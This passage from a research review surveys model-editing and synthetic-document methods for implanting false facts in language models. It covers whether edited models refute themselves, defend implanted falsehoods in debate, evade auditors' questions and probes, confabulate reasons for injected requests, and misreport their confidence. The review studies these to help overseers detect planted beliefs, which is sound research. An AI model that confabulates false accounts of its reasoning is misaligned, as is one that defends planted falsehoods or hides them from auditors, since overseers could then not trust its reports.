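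A surgical edit can also affect more of a response than a forced opening does. ROME changes what one layer computes whenever the tower's name appears, so it can influence later sentences as well as the first. The rates are consistent with this. On false facts, Qwen refuted itself for 26% to 45% of edits made with the three surgical methods, well below the 95.6% for forced openings. Only WISE came near that rate, at up to 84.8%.

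The real updates in the table, such as Humza Yousaf succeeding Nicola Sturgeon as head of the Scottish government, give some support to the idea that models are rejecting falsehoods. Every method that Li and colleagues tested on both datasets had lower rates on real updates than on false facts. The models may also have known many of these updates already, since the unedited Qwen could answer about 61% of the simpler reasoning questions that depended on them. But AlphaEdit's lowest rate on Qwen fell only from 30.8% for false facts to 27.2% for real updates. A model that keeps denying something true, which it may already have known, is not making a sound correction, so AlphaEdit itself seems to be at fault, at least on Qwen.

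A more revealing experiment would force the *edited* model to begin with the old answer, "The answer is Paris." If it then corrected itself to Rome as reliably as the original model corrects Rome to Paris, the new fact would have taken over the old one's role.

### Giving the model a reason for the change

Li and colleagues found that self-refutation almost disappeared when they gave the models a story explaining the new fact. For each edit, another language model wrote a short news article that invented a cause, such as a diplomatic agreement under which engineers dismantled the Eiffel Tower and rebuilt it in Rome. When the unedited Qwen had to start with the false answer, it refuted itself in 95.6% of cases without the article and 6.6% with the article in its prompt. The edited models' rates also fell to nearly zero.

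This shows that the models can accommodate the new answers, but not that giving a cause made the difference. The articles also had to present the new answer as the only current fact and describe the old one as wrong or outdated. A model that accepts the new answer after reading such an article may just be following its prompt, as an unedited model would. An article that repeated the new answer and rejected the old one without giving a cause would have helped separate the two explanations.

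CODE tries to make the effect permanent, so that the model no longer needs the article. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher keeps its original weights and sees the article, while the student doesn't see the article and learns to answer as the teacher does. The student first trains on a sample of the teacher's reasoning, chosen because it makes the new answer most likely. Then the student writes its own responses, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's at every token:

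$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \left[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \big) \right].$$

Here q is the question, y is the student's response, π_θ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and π_T gives the teacher's. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Using the student's own responses matters for self-refutation because if the student writes "The tower is in Rome" and is about to continue with "However", the training compares its probabilities with the teacher's at that point.

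CODE had the lowest self-refutation rates in the table. When the researchers removed the story and kept the rest of the training, the rate on one group of false facts rose from 6.5% to 22.7% in Llama and from 5.8% to 54.4% in Qwen, so much of the benefit came from the story. But a low rate alone doesn't prove that an edit worked, because Llama trained without the first stage refuted itself only 0.9% of the time and got only 10.9% of the individual facts right.

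CODE fine-tunes the model rather than making a narrowly targeted edit, and it takes 569 seconds per fact on a consumer graphics card. Its results suggest that a model is more likely to stand by a new fact if training also changes how the model continues after stating that fact, a step that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit lack.

### Stating a fact and judging it true

An edited model can avoid contradicting itself without treating the new fact as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* uses a true-or-false test to measure how often this happens. Each of nine surgical editing methods made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100.

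On a version of CounterFact, Llama-3-8B completed the original sentence with the new answer after 95.6% to 98.4% of edits, depending on the method, but judged the corresponding statement true after only 46.1% to 76.5%. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-7B, which completed the sentence with the new answer after 65.0% to 93.5% of edits and judged the statement true after 27.0% to 37.3%. With MEMIT, Qwen's rates were 93.4% and 37.3% across edits such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English.

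The scoring compared the edited model with the original. It left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, since those couldn't show an effect. It kept statements that the model judged true before and false after, which may have lowered the scores a little. The number of edits may also matter, because 2,000 edits could do damage that a single edit would not.

The gap makes sense because these methods optimise for "English", not for "True". When the model judges whether the statement is true, it may use a different computation, in which its knowledge of her French origins has more influence.

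A test with negated sentences suggests that an edit can do little more than link a name to a word. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 completed sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with the new answer 69.4% of the time. When the researchers instead edited the model with the negated sentence, teaching it that her language is *not* English, it answered "English" to the ordinary prompt in 81.5% of cases. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model completed negated sentences with the new answer only 6.2% of the time. The published tables also omit results for unedited models, which might handle such sentences badly too.

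An overseer can get opposite impressions of the edit by asking the model to complete the sentence and by asking it whether the new fact is true. The model's answer of "False" is correct about the world, but it doesn't match how the model would complete the sentence.

### Implanting facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared surgical editing with two other ways of making a model adopt a falsehood. They chose 24 false facts, grouped into four classes by how plausible a model was likely to find them.

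| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | A 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |

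Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Kansas voters in fact rejected the amendment, but the description of its passage included a false margin of 52% to 48%, an account of rural turnout and a six-week abortion ban that followed.

In most of the experiments, the team implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the team used the most effective set. For surgical editing, the team broke each fact's description into single-sentence statements and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. These averaged about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and cost around $80 per fact. The team then trained Llama on them together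 with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it links one subject to one object, and a sentence such as the one about the Kansas vote doesn't fit neatly into that form. The edited models often picked up one part of the story without the rest. Making many more differently worded edits for each claim didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that it struggles with a detailed narrative, but they are weaker evidence about a simple edit such as moving the tower.

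### How the implanted facts held up

The researchers first asked open questions about each fact and had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether the response agreed more with the false version or the true one. They discarded ambiguous responses. They then put pressure on the model with further prompts, including one that read, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked it to answer from common sense and what it really believed, not what it had been taught.

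After synthetic document fine-tuning, this warning lowered agreement with the false facts only slightly. When asked about Kansas, the fine-tuned model said the amendment had passed and repeated the invented margin and the six-week ban. The model given only persuasive instructions and the AlphaEdit model both correctly said the amendment had been defeated. The AlphaEdit model began its answer by denying that any fine-tuning bound it, but it may never have absorbed the false result, in which case it had no edit to resist.

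The other tests gave similar results. In one, the researchers showed the model a passage containing the implanted fact, said that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The fine-tuned Kansas model quibbled about the status of the six-week ban and missed the false result of the vote. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model over four turns, pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Fine-tuned models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often conceded.

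Egregious facts were the main exception. A model trained to accept the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, neither fine-tuning nor prompting produced much support for the egregious facts.

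How likely the original model found a false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well fine-tuning would implant it (r² was near 0.6 on most tests). Egregious false claims also needed more varied training documents. The model's agreement with a false claim about programmers' comments was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000. Claims about events after the original training data ended are a weak test of overwriting, because the original model had no record of what happened and often already found the false version plausible.

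More reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length. The team tested six facts from the three classes that conflicted with the model's training data. They asked it for up to 30 steps of reasoning, told it to analyse the question more rigorously, asked it to imagine thinking for as long as a working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one response it acknowledged that recipes commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F, then settled on the implanted 450°F.

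The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. Much stronger reasoning models exist now, and training that rewarded them for checking their own beliefs could change the result.

The fine-tuned models gave up the implanted facts far more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth than after reflection alone. But a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, even though that model knew the truth. The fine-tuned models' change of mind therefore shows how strongly they follow an authoritative source, but is little evidence of whether they had privately recognised the falsehood.

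### What the activations show

A model could defend a false fact while its activations still represented the fact as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, using activations from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-weight model. They then applied the probe to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

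Facts implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning usually passed the probe, except for the most egregious ones. Many facts that the model had received only through instructions also passed, even though models readily dropped them when questioned, so passing this kind of probe does not show that a model will stand by a fact. When the researchers added the warning about false fine-tuning, the probe's results shifted more for the prompted facts than for the fine-tuned ones, consistent with the models' answers.

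The team also ran a stricter test of whether *any* probe of this simple kind could separate the implanted falsehoods from the truth. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to the comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting recent training.

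The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the falsehoods it identified, the activations differed in a way the probe could detect, even where the model's answers showed no difference.

That difference may partly reflect the style of the generated documents rather than disbelief. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable parts, some responded to false claims or hypothetical situations, as expected, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The generated documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did.

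### Why the model can't disown the falsehood

A surgical edit tends to fail under questioning because the model's other knowledge still supports the old answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning changes much of that other knowledge too. For example, a model trained to answer that the Kansas amendment passed also learns invented details about the turnout, the margin and the resulting ban. These details agree with the false answer, so checking the answer against them does not reveal the error.

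Asking such a model what it "actually believes" doesn't get around this. The question assumes that the model still has a belief from before the training and can distinguish it from what the training added. Some of the earlier belief remains when the new fact is egregious, such as a false version of the inverse-square law, because the rest of physics still depends on the true one. Very little may remain when the new fact is a plausible event. The model's firm answer could then accurately report what it would say in almost any context without helping an overseer learn which of its beliefs somebody planted.

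Several experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model can absorb a claim without keeping any usable record of its source. They put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. When asked directly, models recognised from these notices that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on the documents still implanted the false claims, and the notices weakened the effect only for egregious ones. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique made no difference.

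One change did prevent the falsehoods from taking hold. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, then removed the instruction for the test. The model returned to true answers on every class of fact. They suggest that the training tied the claims to a role and left the model's ordinary answers unchanged. This also counts against the idea that models fine-tuned on documents are only playing along. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, a model instructed to pretend abandoned the subtle false facts and those about earlier events much more often than the fine-tuned models did.

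What the training requires of the model appears to matter more than how much it changes the weights. Most of the fine-tuning used additions of rank 64, but rank-one additions also implanted facts firmly after ten passes through the documents. ROME adds the same kind of rank-one matrix, though probably in far fewer places. In principle, a small edit could also implant a fact firmly, but ROME's objective requires much less of the model than training on 40,000 documents does.

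The team also asked fine-tuned models to identify the false information in their recent training. With the simplest form of synthetic document fine-tuning, some models named the right subject. But they named it about as often when the researchers described the information as true, so they were probably mentioning whatever the training had made most prominent. The standard version mixes in web pages and puts a special tag before each document, which teaches the model not to bring up the subject unprompted. With that version, the models could hardly ever identify the implanted fact.

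A less direct question worked better. When asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact, probably because the training documents had so often presented it as surprising. Slocum and colleagues recommend removing such language from the documents when researchers build models to test auditors, which would make this question ineffective too.

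## When asked for reasons, does the model explain the edited fact or make up a story?

An edited model could give an overseer several kinds of answer when asked why it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It might describe consequences of the new fact, such as which river the tower overlooks. It might give grounds for believing the fact, such as who built the tower. Or it might explain where its answer came from, and only this kind of answer could mention the edit. Researchers have thoroughly tested the consequences of edits but have hardly tested the grounds. The best evidence about origins comes from models whose weights had not been given targeted edits.

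### Working out what follows

Changing one fact should change others, which researchers call ripple effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, sorted them into six tests. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the tests look like this:

| Test | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
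| Logical consequence | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| A further fact about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| A description that leads to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Another name for Prince | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
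| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Average scores for ROME, MEMIT and a third editing method, MEND, ranged from 38% to 66%, even though the team counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. The edited models had little trouble with questions that used another name for the subject. They did much worse on logical consequences of the edit when the subject was famous. After ROME edits, GPT-J passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. In a sample of 200 failures by a ROME-edited LLaMA, only 20.5% gave the old answer, while 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant and 45% were responses such as "unknown".

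In the same year, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, tested longer chains with multi-hop questions, which require two to four facts in a row. One chain begins with an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister:

1. Who is the British prime minister? The answer should change from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.
2. Who is Rishi Sunak married to? The answer is Akshata Murty both before and after the edit.
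3. Who is married to the British prime minister? The answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty.

The last question doesn't name Sunak, so the model has to identify him itself. GPT-J answered 40.5% of multi-hop questions correctly before editing and 7.4% after ROME edits, even though the edited model could state every individual fact in 84.6% of the chains of facts behind the questions. Prompting the edited model to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy to 19.9%.

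Surgical edits still do badly on this test in much stronger models. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested Qwen3-32B only on questions it could answer with its original knowledge. After edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it answered 12% to 18% correctly without written reasoning and 7% to 14% with it. Reasoning before answering also reduced the AlphaEdit model's simple recall of the new facts from 97.6% to 35.5%. The team inserted all the facts together, so general damage to the model may explain part of these results.

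Fine-tuning can do far better. Gao's team gave the model a background story for each new fact, had it write and answer multi-step questions with the story in view, and trained it to give the same responses without the story. Its multi-hop score rose to 89% when it answered without written reasoning. When the training examples included reasoning, its score with written reasoning rose to 83%. CODE, which Li and colleagues built to prevent self-refutation, scored up to 83.5% on their own multi-hop tests.

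*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) points out that high scores like these can hide a weakness. If the edit supplies the last fact in a chain, the model only has to produce the word it was trained to say. In Shi's main test set, 241 of 300 cases were of this type, and models given ordinary fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of them right. When the edit supplied an earlier fact, as in the Sunak example, fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights scored about 30%. The unedited models scored 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts. Shi also tried a version of Gao's training on these smaller models, without written reasoning, and they scored only 34% to 38%.

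Shi traced the failure to the activations at phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of". The next step of the computation needs those activations to represent the new country. Near the end of the layers where Qwen2.5-7B uses them, they were closer to the new answer than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards. When Shi replaced them with the original model's activations for the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Training the model directly to produce those activations raised accuracy to 62–71%, higher than the unedited models' accuracy on their own knowledge.

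*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related timing problem in ROME itself. If the edit is in a later layer, the new fact can become available only after the model needed it for the next step. Edited models also tended to give the edited answer regardless of the question. Repeating the edit roughly doubled accuracy on two-hop questions, a gain of at least 15.5 percentage points, but made the models somewhat less accurate on unrelated facts and less fluent.

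An edited model that can't work out what follows from the new fact will probably explain it with what it learned before the edit, for example by saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and overlooks the Seine. Synthetic document fine-tuning makes this less likely. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, a model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity even adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

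### Grounds that somebody supplied

No published study seems to have asked surgically edited models to justify their edited facts. The closest evidence comes from debates that Slocum and colleagues staged, in which models fine-tuned on synthetic documents defended false claims by citing supporting details from the implanted story. The models had learned those false details along with the claim, whereas a ROME edit supplies no supporting details.

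Some editing methods also supply the reasons. *EtCon* (2025) describes a method that gives a model the new answer and asks for step-by-step reasoning that doesn't mention any update. The researchers then write the new fact into the answer and train the model on the result. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edits medical knowledge by having a model write a rationale from a reference text and the correct answer, then installing that rationale. An overseer who asked either edited model for its reasons could get a fluent argument that was prepared as part of the edit. The medical argument might still be sound because it is based on a textbook or research article, whereas the diplomatic agreement that moves the tower to Rome in Li and colleagues' experiments is invented.

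Training can also teach a model to attribute a new fact to the wrong source. When Gao's team supplied facts without a background story, some training examples included reasoning that the user wanted the model to use a fact that conflicted with real-world knowledge. A model trained on such examples tended to treat the fact as a temporary instruction from a user.

### Models that misremember the request

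*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) tests more directly how models account for a change, by altering what they treated as the user's request. Ou recorded a model's activations as it was about to write a haiku on one topic, such as a quark, and removed the part that was not specific to the topic. Ou then asked the model for a haiku about a cellphone and added the quark activations at the last few positions of the prompt, across a range of layers. The prompt never mentioned quarks.

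The experiment used eight pairs of topics and six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. When Ou told the models to repeat the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four models produced haikus clear enough to score, and 99% of these were about the injected topic. Ou also put warnings in the prompt and, in a small separate test, challenged or corrected a model after it answered.

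| What Ou added | Return to the real request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 96 responses from four models |
| A vague warning that something was off | 4% | 96 responses from four models |
| An instruction to re-read the request | 4% | 96 responses from four models |
| A warning that named the real topic | 3% | 96 responses from four models |
| A later challenge: "Are you sure that's what I asked?" | None of 3 cases | One response per case from a 7B model |
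| A later correction that stated the real request | All 3 cases | One response per case from a 7B model |

The three cases in the small test used injected instructions instead of topics (to write in French, to write a sonnet, and not to write a haiku). The specific correction fixed the output, but the model's written reasoning still treated the injected instruction as something the user had said and the correction as a change of mind.

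Warnings produced similar stories. In one response, where the real topic was a quark and the injected one was an antibiotic, the model reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves. Such stories appeared in 29% of the warned responses that Ou examined from the 7B model, and they were more common when the warning named the real topic (46%) than when it was vague (8%). The other 71% asserted the injected topic without such a story. An invented story was sometimes hard to tell from a loose reading of the warning, and a human coder agreed with the AI judge on 21 of 24 responses.

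Ou's experiment changed the model's internal state while it processed one prompt, rather than changing a stored fact. A ROME edit barely changes how the model processes most requests, so a model edited to put the tower in Rome should still be able to repeat the question correctly. It should also be less likely to claim falsely that the user changed their mind, since the user may never have mentioned Rome.

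The injection may not have created a belief about the request, either. Ou took the activations from just before the model began to write, so they may have carried a plan to write about quarks, which would affect both the haiku and the repeated request. As a control, Ou asked for the wrong topic in ordinary text and added a warning that named a different one. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases, so the injection clearly had a stronger effect than a written request, but an injected plan could also have one. A small trial with a model not trained for reasoning showed only a weak effect.

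The models explained the conflict with an everyday cause, that the user had changed their mind. This kind of explanation is the result most likely to carry over to surgical edits, because the prompt contained no record of the intervention, just as a conversation contains no record of a ROME edit.

### A wrong explanation without any tampering

Models can misdescribe their own processing even when nobody has altered them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

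Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but it learned to add by being trained to produce correct continuations, without being told how. If the same is true of facts, an edited model will explain its answer about the tower the way people explain how they know where a landmark is. A false account of where its answer came from would then be poor evidence of an edit, because the unedited model might give an equally false account of why it says "Paris".

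### Confabulation or inference

Psychologists use the term confabulation for false accounts that people give without meaning to deceive. Ou compares the models' stories with choice blindness, which Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. They asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and found that many gave reasons for having chosen it.

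The term fits the invented corrections better than the responses that only asserted the injected topic. But even those corrections could be sincere inferences. If a model's internal state indicates antibiotics while its prompt mentions quarks, the model has some reason to infer that the user asked for both, because users change their minds far more often than anyone tampers with a model's activations. Claude's account of addition could also be an inference, since the schoolbook method is a sensible guess about how anyone adds.

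But an inference should depend on the evidence, and in some of Ou's cases the model's explanation doesn't seem to. After the injected instruction not to write a haiku, the model misquoted the warning, adding a "not" that changed the evidence to fit its story. This single response shows that such misreadings happen, but not how often.

One way to test an explanation is to change the reason it gives. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures the faithfulness of explanations by altering one concept in a question at a time. If an edited model says that the tower is in Rome because Roman engineers built it, researchers could tell it that the engineers were French. If its answer never changes, the engineers were probably not the reason.

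Researchers can also look for the claimed steps in the model's activations. When Claude said it had found the square root of 0.64 by first taking the square root of 64, Anthropic's researchers found signs of that step. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation. The researchers could also confirm that Claude used a step by changing it. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California.

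These methods can show that a stated reason did not produce the answer, but not whether that reason was a sincere guess or a confabulation. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the evidence about where the answer came from. They could show the edited model reliable records that its training texts put the tower in Paris, reliable records that they put it in Rome, or no records, and ask each time why it says "Rome". If the model is inferring the origin, it should change its explanation to fit the records and express doubt when it has none, whereas a confabulating model would give much the same confident explanation each time. The original model could again serve as the observer by reading a transcript in which an assistant places the tower in Rome and explaining the assistant's answer.

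## Does the model's confidence follow the edit?

If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, we can measure its confidence by the probability it assigns to "Rome" or by asking it to state a figure, such as "95%". Nearly all research on confidence after editing measures the probability, but an overseer talking to the model sees only the stated figure.

A model's stated confidence can be far from the probabilities it gives its answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes tests in which unedited models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above those probabilities, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which measure looks better calibrated can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. According to Hase and colleagues, it is also unclear whether models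 express uncertainty through their words or their probabilities, because training on human feedback encourages them to put uncertainty into words or leave it out.

### How researchers measure calibration

To check a model's calibration, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the gaps regardless of direction, while the miscalibration score (MCS) keeps their sign:

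$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|, \qquad \text{MCS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\big).$$

Here n_b is the number of the N answers that fall into bin b, acc(b) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A positive MCS means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

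In an invented example, five answers have an average confidence of 90% and another five have an average of 50%. Four of the five answers in each group are right, so the first group's average confidence is 10 points too high and the second's is 30 points too low. The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 points, and the MCS is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points.

The MCS is average confidence minus average accuracy (70% − 80% in the example), so it can't be positive for a model that is always right or negative for one that is always wrong. This matters for editing because an edit can take a model from almost never giving the target answer to almost always giving it.

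### Underconfidence in edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured answer probabilities in five models before and after editing. Each model had 3 to 8 billion weights and was tested in a base version and a version trained on human feedback. The edits inserted false claims from the WikiData-counterfact and ZsRE datasets, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen.

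The team compared ROME with the prompt-based method IKE and with MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight changes. They tested each model with the wording used for the edit and with a reworded version. They counted the true answer as correct before the edit and the false answer as correct after it. If an answer had several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

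ROME usually improved calibration on prompts with the original wording. On WikiData-counterfact, the ECE fell in eight of the ten models. With reworded prompts, the ECE rose in six models and fell in four, and the MCS moved towards underconfidence in all ten. The table gives these scores in percentage points.

| Model | Base version, before | Base version, after ROME | Human-feedback version, before | Human-feedback version, after ROME |
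|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −3.2 | −10.4 | +10.4 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7.6 | −14.3 | +13.2 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.3 | −14.3 | +3.8 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.1 | −15.7 | −1.6 | −12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.5 | −2.1 | +5.3 | −0.5 |

On ZsRE the score moved in the same direction in nine of the ten models.

An edited model can be underconfident and still be surer of the new facts than it was of the old ones. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the published scores imply that the average probability on reworded prompts rose from about 13% before the edit to 55% after it. Accuracy rose slightly more, from 25% to 69%. The original models are also an odd baseline, because both versions of Qwen gave the expected true answer 0% of the time, which looks more like a formatting problem than ignorance. A model with no right answers can't score as underconfident, so Qwen's large shift is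 partly due to how underconfidence is measured.

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because editing aims to make the new answer the most probable one. If "Syria" has a probability of 55%, no other answer can be more probable, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will say "Syria" every time. The edit has then succeeded, and nothing raises the probability further.

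This explains how accuracy can exceed probability, but it fits some results better than others. With the original wording, ROME raised Llama 3 8B's average probability to about 94%, so the method did not stop as soon as the new answer was ahead. Most of the shortfall appeared when the wording changed. The edit may carry over only partly to new wordings, leaving the old answer with some of the probability. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, also left most models underconfident on reworded prompts, so damage to the weights can't be the whole explanation. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) attributes the limits of prompt-based edits to "stubborn" facts, which gained so much probability in the original training that a new fact in the prompt can't fully displace them. MEND had no consistent effect on the score and often failed to install the new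 answer.

Training on human feedback had the opposite effect to editing, in most cases making models more confident relative to their accuracy. After ROME edits, all five human-feedback versions had scores closer to zero than their base versions. Hasegawa and colleagues propose using such models to reduce underconfidence. But having two opposite errors cancel on average doesn't make a model's confidence a better guide to which edited answers are reliable. The team left the effect of many edits to one model for later work.

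### Confidence that spreads to the wrong questions

Edited models can also give the new answer too much probability when the question is about something else. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, made edits such as changing the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs, then asked questions for which the new answer could not be right. For questions about another property of the same subject, such as the year Microsoft was founded, the unedited GPT-J gave the new answer an average probability of 0.6%. This rose to 54.2% after ROME edits and 33.5% after MEMIT edits. The probability of the correct answer fell from 7.0% to 1.8% with ROME.

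When the question shared only the relation, such as "Who is the founder of Amazon?", ROME raised the target's probability to only 2.5%. This fits how ROME works, because its edit responds to the subject's name. A high probability for "Rome" may therefore reflect the mention of the Eiffel Tower more than how firmly the model places the tower in Rome. That probability would be a poor guide to the model's confidence unless researchers also checked questions such as "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"

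A third way to estimate confidence is to reword a question several times and see how much the answers vary. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even a single edit made a model's answers vary more across rewordings, including when the model scored perfectly on tests of the edit and of unrelated facts. In one case, they edited a model to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. When they then asked whether his teammate Stephen Curry had ever changed teams, the model said that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. Before the edit, it had correctly said that Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors.

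### What the model says about its confidence

No published study seems to have measured how targeted edits to a model's weights change the confidence it states in the edited fact. The little evidence available comes from unedited models or from related questions, such as whether a model can tell in advance that it will be able to answer. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that editing studies don't usually test that judgement either.

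The closest evidence comes from a multiple-choice test in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to answer from memory by choosing the old answer, the new answer or "uncertain". They chose the new answer much less often than standard tests of the same edits would suggest. With one method, RLEdit, the average log probability of the new answer exceeded that of the old one by 8.17, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1 if the logarithms are natural, but the model did not keep this preference when shown the options. Choosing "uncertain" is a crude report of confidence, but the result shows that a large change in probability does not always carry over to a question about what the model remembers.

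Studies of how unedited models produce a confidence figure lead to conflicting predictions about edited ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the model's stated confidence depended on activations after the answer, and that disturbing the activations that produce the answer had no effect on it. This suggests that the model separately assesses how well the answer fits the question. If so, surviving knowledge of Paris could make an edited model unsure of Rome. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) instead found that the components that inflate confidence respond to whichever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. In that case, the edited model should be about as sure of Rome as the original was of Paris.

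*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some support to the second prediction. In its experiments, a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. When the researchers shifted the activations associated with stated confidence in Gemma 4, the model's decisions to abstain shifted too. An edited model's stated confidence might therefore help predict whether it will keep the answer "Rome", even if it does little to predict whether that answer is correct.

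An edited model's high confidence in Rome could also come from the Eiffel Tower's fame rather than from the edit. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that unedited models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model had known the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its confidence. Since the Eiffel Tower is just as famous after the edit, a model could be as confident in Rome as it was in Paris without drawing on either fact. To help detect this, researchers could ask both the original and the edited model to rate their confidence in Paris, Rome and a city that neither would name, such as Madrid.

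Many of the models used in editing research may be too small for such a test. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when simply asked for a percentage, give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If a model gives 95% for every answer, its stated confidence can't follow an edit.

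### Choosing between memory and a document

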